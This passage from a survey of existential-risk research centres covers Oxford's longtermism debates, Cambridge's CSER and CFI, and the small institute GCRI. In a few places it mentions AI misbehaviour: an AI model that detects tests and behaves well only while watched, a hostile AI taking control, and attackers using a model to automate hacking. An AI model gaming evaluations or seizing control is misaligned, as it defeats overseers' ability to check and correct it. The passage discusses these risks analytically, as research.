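or about one in 300 billion. The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by about 2.8 × 10^−19. Multiplied by 10^24 future lives, that comes to roughly 300,000 lives for $100.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 are to come | If 10^18 are to come | If 10^24 are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
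| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Only AI safety does better than malaria nets on the most cautious estimate of future lives, and its figure has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge having no hard quantitative evidence for these estimates. If both percentages were 0.001%, $100 would save only 0.001 lives on the cautious estimate, but they consider that combination unreasonable.

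Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the argument would fail if we discounted welfare even modestly just because it is in the future. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, though economists are more divided.

Another concern is whether to act on tiny probabilities. Suppose we can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill list this among the weakest points in their case. They reply that $1 billion spent on AI safety would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that people already wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks. That reply works better for governments than for individuals, because at the same rate a $10,000 donation would have only a one in ten billion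 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

Greaves and MacAskill also admit we may be missing the considerations that matter most. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of promoting science. They argue we should still act on our best estimates, and that it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to do harm as good.

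### Why high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the argument's most persistent critics, worked at the institute. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argued that longtermism may apply to fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. The institute published his critique in the same month as the 2021 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, as the next number in the same series.

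Many longtermists believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that these beliefs are in tension. He calculates by the century, but the reasoning is the same by the year. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, every year, as in the calculation from fossils. Adding together the chances of surviving one year, two years and so on gives the expected number of years to come:

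(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)^2 + (1 − *r*)^3 + … = (1 − *r*)/*r* ≈ 1/*r*

A risk of 20% per century, slightly above Ord's one in six, is about 1 in 450 per year. If that risk stayed constant, humanity could expect to last about 450 more years.

Now suppose we could remove all risk for one year. This would prevent a catastrophe with probability *r*, and the future we saved would last 1/*r* years on average, so the expected gain is *r* × 1/*r*, or one year. The gain is the same at any level of risk, because a higher risk makes it more likely that we prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future we save.

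If a project reduces risk by a fixed amount, a high background risk makes it less valuable. The last column of this table gives the value of subtracting one in a million from this year's risk.

| Constant annual risk | Expected future | Gain from removing all of this year's risk | Gain from cutting it by one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 450 (about 20% per century) | 450 years | 1 year | 4 hours |
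| 1 in 10,000 (about 1% per century) | 10,000 years | 1 year | 4 days |
| 1 in 1 million (about 0.01% per century) | 1 million years | 1 year | 1 year |

An extra year for all of humanity is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that reducing these risks could be quite valuable. But at a risk of 20% per century, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives would fall to about 40 billion. Spending $100 on AI safety would then save about 0.04 lives instead of 100, only slightly more than spending it on malaria nets. The figure would be 100 times higher if the risk from AI were one in ten, as Ord estimates, instead of 0.1%. Spending on AI safety could still be an excellent use of money, but its advantage over malaria nets would no longer be astronomical.

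### Three mistakes in common estimates

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to well-known calculations. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming humanity could survive on Earth for another billion years. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as something we can change today. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists think it is now.

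He also argues that researchers often ignore the other dangers humanity faces. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of a $250 billion program that would reduce the risk of catastrophic pandemics by 1%. In one of their models, it cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. But people saved from a pandemic might still die in a nuclear war. With a total risk of 20% per century, Thorstad raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health programs. At a total risk of 1% per century, the other dangers make almost no difference, but limiting the benefit to this century still raises the cost to between $1,800 and $5,000.

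His remaining objection is that longtermists often assume the future population will stay near the largest number that the Earth or other planets can support. But birth rates have been falling for decades, and in most rich countries they are already too low to keep the population steady. Thorstad cites the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who project that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue. Groups with high birth rates might eventually reverse the decline, but their birth rates are falling too. He does not try to predict the number of digital beings, which could matter far more to the total if they are possible and have lives of value.

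### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad agrees that reducing risk now could have astronomical value if humanity is in a temporary period of danger, which Carl Sagan called a "time of perils". Suppose the risk starts at 20% per century and later falls permanently to 0.01%. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of civilization if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, and about 27 if it lasts ten. If it lasts 50, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

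Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall are weak. Colonies on other planets could survive an asteroid that hit the Earth, but they probably couldn't stop a hostile AI that had already taken control here. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that safety research can create new dangers, since a technology for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could also send them toward it.

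He does not address whether advanced AI will end the dangerous period by managing other risks, because he considers the question too large for the same paper. This gap is important because Greaves and MacAskill think that an AI in control of civilization could keep its power for as long as civilization lasts. It might therefore also keep other risks low, whether or not people would want to live under it.

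*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that longtermists do not have to be confident that the danger will pass. Suppose the risk this year is 1 in 450, with a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million next year and stay there, and a 99% chance that it will never change. The expected future is then more than 10,000 years, and removing this year's risk is worth about 23 years, compared with one year if the risk were certain to stay the same. Nearly all of that value comes from the unlikely case in which the risk falls.

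Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. It also suggests that the annual risk, even if constant, might be far below 0.1%. A lower constant risk makes a fixed reduction more valuable, but removing all risk for a year is still worth only one year.

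The better reply is that risk could fall and stay low. Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume that this will happen, but they don't give us reason to think it has almost no chance. The value of reducing risk now would then depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability is extremely small, we must again ask whether to act on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

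### After the closure

The institute closed in July 2025 and gave no reason on its website. It left its research agendas and papers online and said interested researchers would continue parts of the work. Greaves is a professor at Oxford, and Thorstad is now at Vanderbilt University. Graduates of the institute's economics training program went on to universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

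*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, collects 30 chapters by supporters and critics, including a version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper. In another chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective under standard models of population. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's chapter argues that governments can justify doing more to prevent catastrophes without appealing to the far future.

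## Studying many risks with many methods: Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

The two Oxford institutes put much of their effort into working out which problems matter most, while researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) have focused more on how a catastrophe would happen. The Cambridge researchers borrow methods from ecology, history and engineering, and some of them doubt that a small group of like-minded people should decide which futures are worth protecting.

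### How the center began

Price and Tallinn met in the back of a taxi in Copenhagen in 2011 and talked about how little research there was on global catastrophic risks. They raised this with Rees, who had long pressed Cambridge to engage with major policy questions. At a panel that CSER (2021) held for its tenth anniversary, Tallinn said the founders had three different visions: close links with the British government, more attention for the subject worldwide, and deep academic research. The center has tried to pursue all three.

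When Cambridge announced the center in November 2012, it had no premises or long-term funding. Price asked the Future of Humanity Institute for help, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed research there, did much of the work to set it up. Metacast's *Human extinction* describes him as the center's founding executive director. According to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, seed money from Tallinn paid for the early work, and a Cambridge humanities center hosted it. Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta applied to the European Research Council for a five-year program, "A New Science of Existential Risk". They hoped to hire a full team in spring 2014, but the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015.

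The new center also had to persuade other scientists to take it seriously. Lalitha Sundaram, a synthetic biologist, recalled that magazines ran articles about "supermen" saving the world in her first week. She worried that people would dismiss the center as doom-mongering or a vanity project. She and her colleagues chose to work with the scientists who develop risky technologies instead of accusing them of being the risk.

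The center has changed leaders several times. *New CSER Director* announced that Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, would take over in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's grant notice, *University of Cambridge*, explains that the institute had paid for a five-year director's post, but Connelly left after about 18 months to run AI initiatives at Columbia. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered his successor only a one-year contract and made any permanent post depend on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, became director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*.

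At the start of 2025, CSER listed 18 full-time staff, ten of them in research posts. They work on biological, environmental and AI risks, and on how to manage dangerous technology in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh has moved to the Leverhulme Centre, which belongs to the same institute.

### Why study risks together?

At the anniversary panel, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that "how could climate change kill everyone" is the wrong question. He would rather ask how particular amounts of warming would make the world less safe. For example, a long drought could raise food prices, bring down a government and help start a war between nuclear-armed neighbors. A list that gives each hazard its own probability would count the resulting deaths under nuclear war, and a reader might conclude that climate change hardly mattered.

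The damage also depends on where a disaster happens and how well people can cope with it. In 2021 Lara Mani, a researcher at the center, and two colleagues compared the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines with the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland. Pinatubo's eruption was about 100 times larger, but the Icelandic one closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion, several times as much as Pinatubo. Mani and her colleagues identified seven places where shipping lanes, undersea cables or important factories are so close to volcanoes that even a moderate eruption could disrupt trade or communications around the world.

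Interactions between hazards are much harder to measure than single hazards. Ten hazards make 45 pairs, and researchers have little data on most of those pairs. Researchers who study interactions can often show that a standard estimate leaves something out, but they usually cannot say what the corrected figure should be.

### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Pluralists also object to letting one moral theory define the subject. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made this case most sharply in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both worked in the field they criticised, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at CSER.

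Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism and strong longtermism with total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Someone who accepts all of this will believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value and that we have an overwhelming duty not to lose it. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every writer they criticize accepts every part.

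Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is about definitions. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. That puts a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same class as a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. They think most people would find this strange. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men.

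Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's potential, looks more neutral. He suggests that people first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that we cannot tell which risks threaten our potential until we know what it is. Becoming safe also requires choices between values. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else sees it as a precaution. In another paper, Bostrom considered whether preventing the misuse of future inventions might require surveillance of almost everyone. Some people would accept that, but others would fear a dictator taking control of the system.

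Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's advice on AI. Ord considers AI the largest risk, but recommends research on making it safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp notice that researchers in the field are more willing to stop dangerous work in biology, and suspect this is because AI is central to the future those researchers want.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society from the scientific study of catastrophes and extinction. Scientists could then estimate the chance of a nuclear winter without first agreeing on what makes a future good. Journalists often report Ord's total of one in six as the chance of extinction, although it includes collapses and dystopias that people would survive. Keeping the subjects apart might also prevent this mistake. Cremer and Kemp want the public to help decide which risks are worth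 taking. In a 2024 version, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) strengthen their criticism by arguing that the dominant approach suits the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger.

One reply is that these scholars explore ideas and governments make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the scholars want influence and are getting it, since a UN Secretary-General's report mentioned existential risk and Boris Johnson, while prime minister, cited Ord.

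Defenders can also point out that nearly every ethical theory condemns causing extinction. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, so much of the research is unaffected by their criticism, which applies mainly to judgments about stagnation, dystopia and collapse. The center's own wording avoids most of the problem. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, written evidence to the British Parliament by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, describes the center's subject as risks that could lead to extinction or the collapse of civilization and does not mention lost potential.

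Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular moral view may still be correct. Public opinion is also hard to measure. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. When the question said that survivors would go on to a wonderful future, about three quarters thought so. If answers depend this much on wording, whoever writes the questions for a public consultation will have a lot of power over the result, and future people cannot take part.

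The complaint about AI has weakened because many people in the field have since called for pauses or limits on AI development, but Cremer and Kemp's point about definitions still holds.

### Four methods

In a 2018 paper, Shahar Avin and colleagues at the center proposed classifying risks by which critical system would fail, how the harm would spread around the world, and why people would fail to prevent or limit it. For example, an engineered virus attacks human bodies, spreads by copying itself and traveling with its hosts, and might get out of control if a laboratory hid an accident. An asteroid could throw up dust that spreads through the atmosphere and ruins harvests.

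This classification helps identify measures that work against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a very large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but each could block sunlight and cause famine, so the same emergency food supplies would help after any of them. The classification does not show how likely each disaster is, which a government with a limited budget also needs to know.

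In a 2020 review, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox examined how researchers estimate those probabilities. They compared methods by how rigorous they are, how well they handle uncertainty, how easily a small team can use them, and how useful the results are to policymakers. One method extrapolates from past events, such as asteroid impacts. Another, the fault tree, breaks a disaster into steps. Suppose there are two serious false alarms about a nuclear attack each year, each with a 1% chance of reaching a leader as a real attack, and a 5% chance that the leader then launches. The chance of an accidental war would be about 2 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 1,000 a year. The calculation is easy to check, but it leaves out any route to war that nobody thought of.

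Researchers can also survey experts or use a structured process in which the experts explain and revise their answers. Beard and his colleagues found no single best method. They were more worried that researchers kept repeating figures from poor applications of a method when better ones were available. Anyone who quotes a probability of catastrophe should therefore check how it was estimated.

Relevant studies are hard to find because they are scattered across many disciplines. In 2020 Gorm Shackelford and colleagues described a bibliography that volunteers and a machine-learning program kept up to date. In its first ten months, 51 people read 10,001 abstracts and marked which ones were relevant to existential or global catastrophic risk. The program learned from their decisions and sorted new papers each month.

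Such a program has to balance missing relevant papers against flagging irrelevant ones. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 new papers are relevant. If the program flags 950 papers, including 190 of the relevant ones, it has found 95% of them, and a person has to read fewer than a tenth of the abstracts. But four out of five flagged papers are irrelevant, and ten relevant ones are missing. A stricter setting would save more reading but miss more relevant papers. The program also learns from its readers' judgments of relevance, so any blind spots they share will carry over into the bibliography.

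The center uses horizon scans to look for problems that have not yet attracted much attention. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues published one on biological engineering in 2017. The participants suggested 70 issues. They scored these individually, which makes it harder for a senior colleague to sway everyone else, and dropped the weaker ones. They then researched the remaining issues, discussed them as a group and scored them again. The final list had 20 issues that the group considered new, important worldwide and little known outside the field. They included crops that use sunlight more efficiently and microbes that can make illegal drugs.

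A second scan in 2020 used a larger and more international group of 38 people. This method is cheap and draws on knowledge not yet published in journals. But the result depends on who takes part, and a list of 20 possibilities is hard to prove wrong. The method would be more convincing if researchers counted, ten years later, how many of the issues had become important.

### "Climate Endgame"

Kemp and ten colleagues published "Climate Endgame" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They argued that scientists had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, including the collapse of societies worldwide and human extinction. They did not claim that these outcomes were likely, but argued that it is sensible to plan for unlikely disasters if they are bad enough, just as people insure their houses against fire.

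They proposed a research program on warming of 3°C or more by 2100. Researchers would study whether climate change could cause mass extinctions, how it could kill large numbers of people, and how one failure could lead to others through war, political instability or financial crisis. They would then combine the results with evidence on other global dangers in an "integrated catastrophe assessment".

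One of their examples is extreme heat. About 30 million people live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C. In a scenario with high emissions and a growing population, that number could rise to two billion by 2070. The affected areas would include seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and parts of two countries with nuclear weapons. Heat alone would not wipe out humanity, but it could weaken the governments responsible for those laboratories and weapons.

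Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected in the same journal that researchers already pay too much attention to extreme scenarios. Many studies of climate damage assume very high emissions, which look increasingly unlikely as clean energy gets cheaper. They said scientists should neither overstate nor understate catastrophic risks. Kemp and his colleagues replied that moderate emissions could still cause severe warming if the climate is more sensitive than expected or if warming releases more carbon from forests and frozen ground.

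The objection is strong against the figure of two billion, which depends on a pessimistic scenario, but weaker against the proposal for more research. Researchers can assume very high emissions and still study only crop yields or sea levels, without considering what governments and armies would do next.

### Forecasting the misuse of AI

In February 2018, 26 researchers from 14 organizations published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence". Avin led the work with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, and their co-authors included people from OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The paper considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over the next five years or so.

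They expected AI to make existing attacks easier, so more people could carry them out against more targets. A criminal who writes to each victim personally can deceive only a few people a day, but a program could write thousands of personal messages. They also expected new attacks that no human could perform unaided, such as imitating someone's voice convincingly. They recommended that researchers think about misuse before publishing and consider holding back some results.

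OpenAI tried this in 2019, when it delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. At the time, the warnings could easily have seemed exaggerated.

They look much better now. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on a link in a personalized email that AI had researched and written. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while ordinary spam got 12%. The same year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organizations, with AI doing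 80% to 90% of the work. Attacks with this much automation came after the five-year period the report considered.

The forecasts of physical attacks have been less accurate outside war. In one scenario, a cleaning robot enters a finance ministry, recognizes the minister and explodes. Terrorists have not adopted such robots, though armies now use drones that can follow a target without a pilot. The report correctly predicted that convincing fake videos would become easy to make, but there is less evidence that they have changed election results. The authors gave few probabilities, so nobody can fairly score the forecasts overall. They were right about the general direction, and their work also shows how hard it is to predict when a threat will arrive.

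### Nuclear weapons and societal collapse

Under Amadae, the center has put new effort into its work on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes a free textbook and online course that CSER produced with the University of Helsinki and launched in 2026. Amadae says many Cold War arms control experts have died, so a new generation has to learn the subject. She also wants ordinary citizens to understand it, since they pay for the weapons and would suffer if they were used.

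She also connects nuclear weapons with AI. A leader who has about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch may rely on an AI system for advice, and some of these systems tend to escalate conflicts quickly. An analyst who studied only AI or only nuclear weapons could easily miss that danger.

The center's 2026 conference covered climate breakdown, AI and threats to health, and emphasized how to govern them, according to C2D3's *CSER's Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2026). The center is also hiring for a publicly funded program to help civil servants find and use research. The post is funded until July 2029, according to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026).

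In 2025, Kemp, now an affiliate of the center, published *Goliath's Curse*, a history of societal collapse. He argues that inequality and competition among elites made many past states fragile, and that ordinary people were often better off after those states fell. He expects a collapse today to be far worse, because people depend on global supply chains and few could go back to growing their own food.

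## Treating AI as one broad subject: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Cambridge's other center, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), studies only AI, but nearly every aspect of it. CFI began as a proposal that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped develop while running CSER. After inviting universities to propose unusually bold research, the Leverhulme Trust (2016) chose four new centers and promised each up to £10 million over ten years. The other three would study forensic science, new materials and ways to limit climate change. The trust wanted CFI to create a new field of research on the long-term impacts of AI.

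Four universities took part. Price directed the center from Cambridge, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Bostrom led the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, at Berkeley. Stephen Cave, a philosopher, became executive director in July 2016. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the grant to create about ten postdoctoral posts. He also hoped ten years of funding would show talented people that they could make a career in the subject, which short grants had rarely done.

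CSER's researchers ask how AI might contribute to a catastrophe. CFI was meant to keep long-term safety at its core but cover many other questions about AI. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists some of CFI's first projects, including giving machines human values, regulating autonomous weapons and asking whether an AI could be a person. Price later described ten projects, most involving more than one institution. He used them to recruit researchers from other fields who might not have thought of working on AI.

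### Near-term and long-term research

When CFI opened, most researchers who worried about AI belonged to one of two groups. One studied existing problems, such as biased algorithms and the loss of privacy. The other studied what might happen if machines became far more capable than people. Some in the first group called the second group's concerns a distraction, and some in the second thought their problem was far more important than any other. In 2019 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the two groups should work together.

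The case for treating AI as one subject is that present harms and future dangers often have the same causes. A company rushing to release a product may skip tests for both bias and dangerous abilities. Engineers do not fully understand how their models reach decisions, so a bank may be unable to explain why its software refused a loan, and an AI company may be unable to tell what a powerful model is trying to do. Independent testing and a duty to report accidents would help with both kinds of problem. Researchers who study present harms also know a lot about how companies respond to rules, and anyone planning for more powerful systems needs that knowledge.

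However, some remedies do not carry over. An auditor can check a hiring program for bias by giving it pairs of similar applicants and comparing its decisions. This method would reveal little about a model that can detect a test and behave well until the test ends.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl of the Future of Humanity Institute and Jess Whittlestone of CFI argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the conflict. They found that people use these labels to describe four different things, and that an issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, today's AI systems collect a lot of personal data, which may gradually change how much privacy people expect.

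| Dimension | "Near-term" | "Long-term" | Changing expectations of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist now | Much more advanced systems | Near-term |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future | Long-term |
| Certainty | Problems we understand fairly well | Speculative problems | Somewhere between |
| Extremity | Effects of any size | Mainly very large effects | Possibly large |

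Capabilities and impacts are about time, while certainty and extremity are more often people's reasons for choosing one problem over another. All four are matters of degree, so sorting researchers into two camps hides many possible positions and can leave important questions unstudied. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that too few people were studying the lasting effects of current AI, such as whether biased systems could make inequality permanent, and they put most of their own work in that area. They placed the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, firmly among those studying the immediate effects of existing systems, while CFI's work covered a much wider range.

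Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the labels can lead people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superintelligence soon, and concluded that it was not a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether it was important and useful to work on the problem yet.

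Clearer terms would not end the disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that the problems with the most extreme effects are often the ones we understand least, so a funder with money for one project still has to choose. People also differ on whether they owe more to the worst-off today or to future generations. But one old objection to worrying about advanced AI is now much weaker. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Many abilities that seemed distant then now exist, and researchers can study them directly.

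### Testing AI like an animal

One of CFI's research programs compares different kinds of intelligence. An AI system may score highly in a game because it has learned a general skill or because it has learned tricks that work only in that game. Psychologists who study crows and apes have a similar problem. They can't ask an animal how it found the food, so they change the task in small ways until a simple trick would no longer work.

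In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Marta Halina and their colleagues turned these experiments into a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. Entrants trained programs to find food in a simulated arena. The entrants knew which objects might appear but had not seen the tests. In some tests, food rolled behind a wall, and the program had to work out that it was still there. In others, the food was inside a transparent tube, so the program had to go around to the open end instead of pushing against the side. The best entries failed more than half of the tests.

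Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the same tests to 52 children aged six to ten. The children and the programs were about equally good at simple navigation, but the children did much better when they had to make a detour or find hidden food. Those programs are long out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to current AI. The method is still useful because developers cannot try every possible task before releasing a model and need tests that predict how it will handle new ones. CFI returned to the question of how to test AI in October 2025, when it helped organize *The Next Turing Tests*, a King's E-Lab conference in Cambridge. The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation, which machines can now do.

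### Stories about AI

Cave and Kanta Dihal, a literary scholar, studied about 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and found four common hopes for AI, each with a matching fear. People hope that AI will help them live longer, but fear losing their humanity. They want machines to do their work, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will be perfect companions, but worry that people will stop needing each other. And they want AI to give them power over their enemies, but fear that it will turn against them.

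Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked 1,078 people in Britain how they felt about these eight possibilities. Only two, an easier life and a longer one, caused more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, and many felt they had no influence over how it developed.

These beliefs could affect how countries govern AI. Voters who imagine a metal robot may not notice software that helps decide who gets a loan, and they may dismiss a serious warning because it sounds like a film. But the survey measured only what people think, and it is much harder to show that stories caused those beliefs or that the beliefs changed any policy. Most of the best-known stories come from a few rich countries. The Templeton World Charity Foundation later paid for a CFI project on how other cultures imagine AI, which Dihal led with Sarah Dillon.

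### Risks and governance

The work on stories also led to research on catastrophic risk. In 2018 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the common claim that countries are in a race to develop AI. A real race could encourage developers to neglect safety, but they argued that talking about a race is dangerous too, even if nobody has started one. If two governments would prefer to move carefully but each believes the other is racing, both have a reason to speed up, and each will take the other's speed as proof that it was right. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that researchers describe AI as a shared project instead, which is a modest remedy now that companies and governments are competing.

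In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, CFI's Haydn Belfield and colleagues published a paper on computing power as a part of AI development that governments could control. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset, but training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips. Governments can count chips and restrict their sale, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Officials could use a register of large chip purchases to see who is able to build a dangerous system. Governments could also use their control of computing power to help university researchers and others whose work benefits the public, so the same policy could address present inequalities as well as future risks.

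Sastry and colleagues warned that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power, and recommended exempting small-scale computing. Controls on chips also become weaker as algorithms improve. If a new method needs only a tenth as much computing power, a developer can train an equally capable model while staying well below a limit it would once have exceeded.

### Does a wide remit dilute work on catastrophe?

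Someone who thinks AI could end civilization may find the range of subjects at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) frustrating. CFI's *About the project* lists subjects from automated warfare to feminist AI, design and the natural environment. The founding grant was at most about £1 million a year. If a center divided that equally among ten projects, each would get £100,000, perhaps enough for one researcher and some expenses. If only two of the projects dealt with catastrophe, four fifths of the money would go to other subjects.

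One reply is that breadth can improve the work on catastrophe. A philosopher who studied stories and a specialist in existential risk co-wrote the paper on the AI race, and a narrower center might not have employed both. CSER is also nearby, so CFI does not have to cover every danger itself.

A stronger reply is that without CFI's broad proposal, the £10 million would probably have gone to an unrelated subject, so any work on catastrophe that the grant paid for was a gain. The Leverhulme Trust funds academic research in many disciplines, and it was not choosing between CFI and a center devoted to preventing extinction. This reply is less convincing for a private donor whose main concern is extinction, because that donor could give to a more specialized group.

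### Teaching and the Institute for Technology and Humanity

CFI also runs degree programs. It started Britain's first master's degree in the ethics of AI, which was entering its fourth year in late 2023, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*. The students included senior people from most of the major technology companies, as well as lawyers, journalists, artists and National Health Service staff. CFI had just added a second master's degree, in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms, and planned a doctoral program.

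The Future of Humanity Institute avoided teaching because it takes time from research, but teaching has advantages for a center that depends on a temporary grant. Students pay fees, and a university that has promised them a degree needs people to teach it. The Institute for Technology and Humanity reports that CFI's recent appointments include two assistant professors with teaching duties. One is Lucius Caviola, who helped run the 2019 study of how people judge human extinction. Graduates may also take what they learn into companies and public agencies, though nobody seems to have measured how much this changes their decisions.

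The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which Cave co-directs, is part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities and houses both CFI and CSER. It also includes the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, whose researchers build AI systems themselves. One of that center's doctoral students worked on software for people with disabilities who type by moving their eyes. Anna Korhonen, who directed the center when the institute opened, hoped that people trained in the humanities would have more influence on how engineers develop AI. The institute lists 53 people across the three centers and its central staff.

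Neither Cambridge nor the Leverhulme Trust appears to have announced a renewal of CFI's founding grant, although the center still describes itself as funded by the trust. CFI's new executive director, Rachel Adams, founded the Global Centre on AI Governance, which promotes fairer access to AI and a wider say in how countries govern it. Cave remains academic director. Imperial and Berkeley are still partners, but CFI no longer lists Oxford, where its main link was the Future of Humanity Institute. Cambridge is asking companies as well as philanthropists to support the center. Money from AI companies could make it harder for CFI's researchers to convince people that their advice on regulating those companies is independent.

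## Working outside universities: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and other small institutes

Unlike the two Cambridge centers, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has never had a host university or an office. Its founders, Baum and Barrett, planned from the start for its staff to work remotely. GCRI reported in 2020 that it had no empty offices to pay for when the pandemic began and that its work had changed fairly little.

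### The case for staying small

A small institute can do some things very cheaply. In 2019 GCRI started a program to advise people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks. According to GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), more than 50 people took part, and the main expense was a $150 subscription to a phone service.

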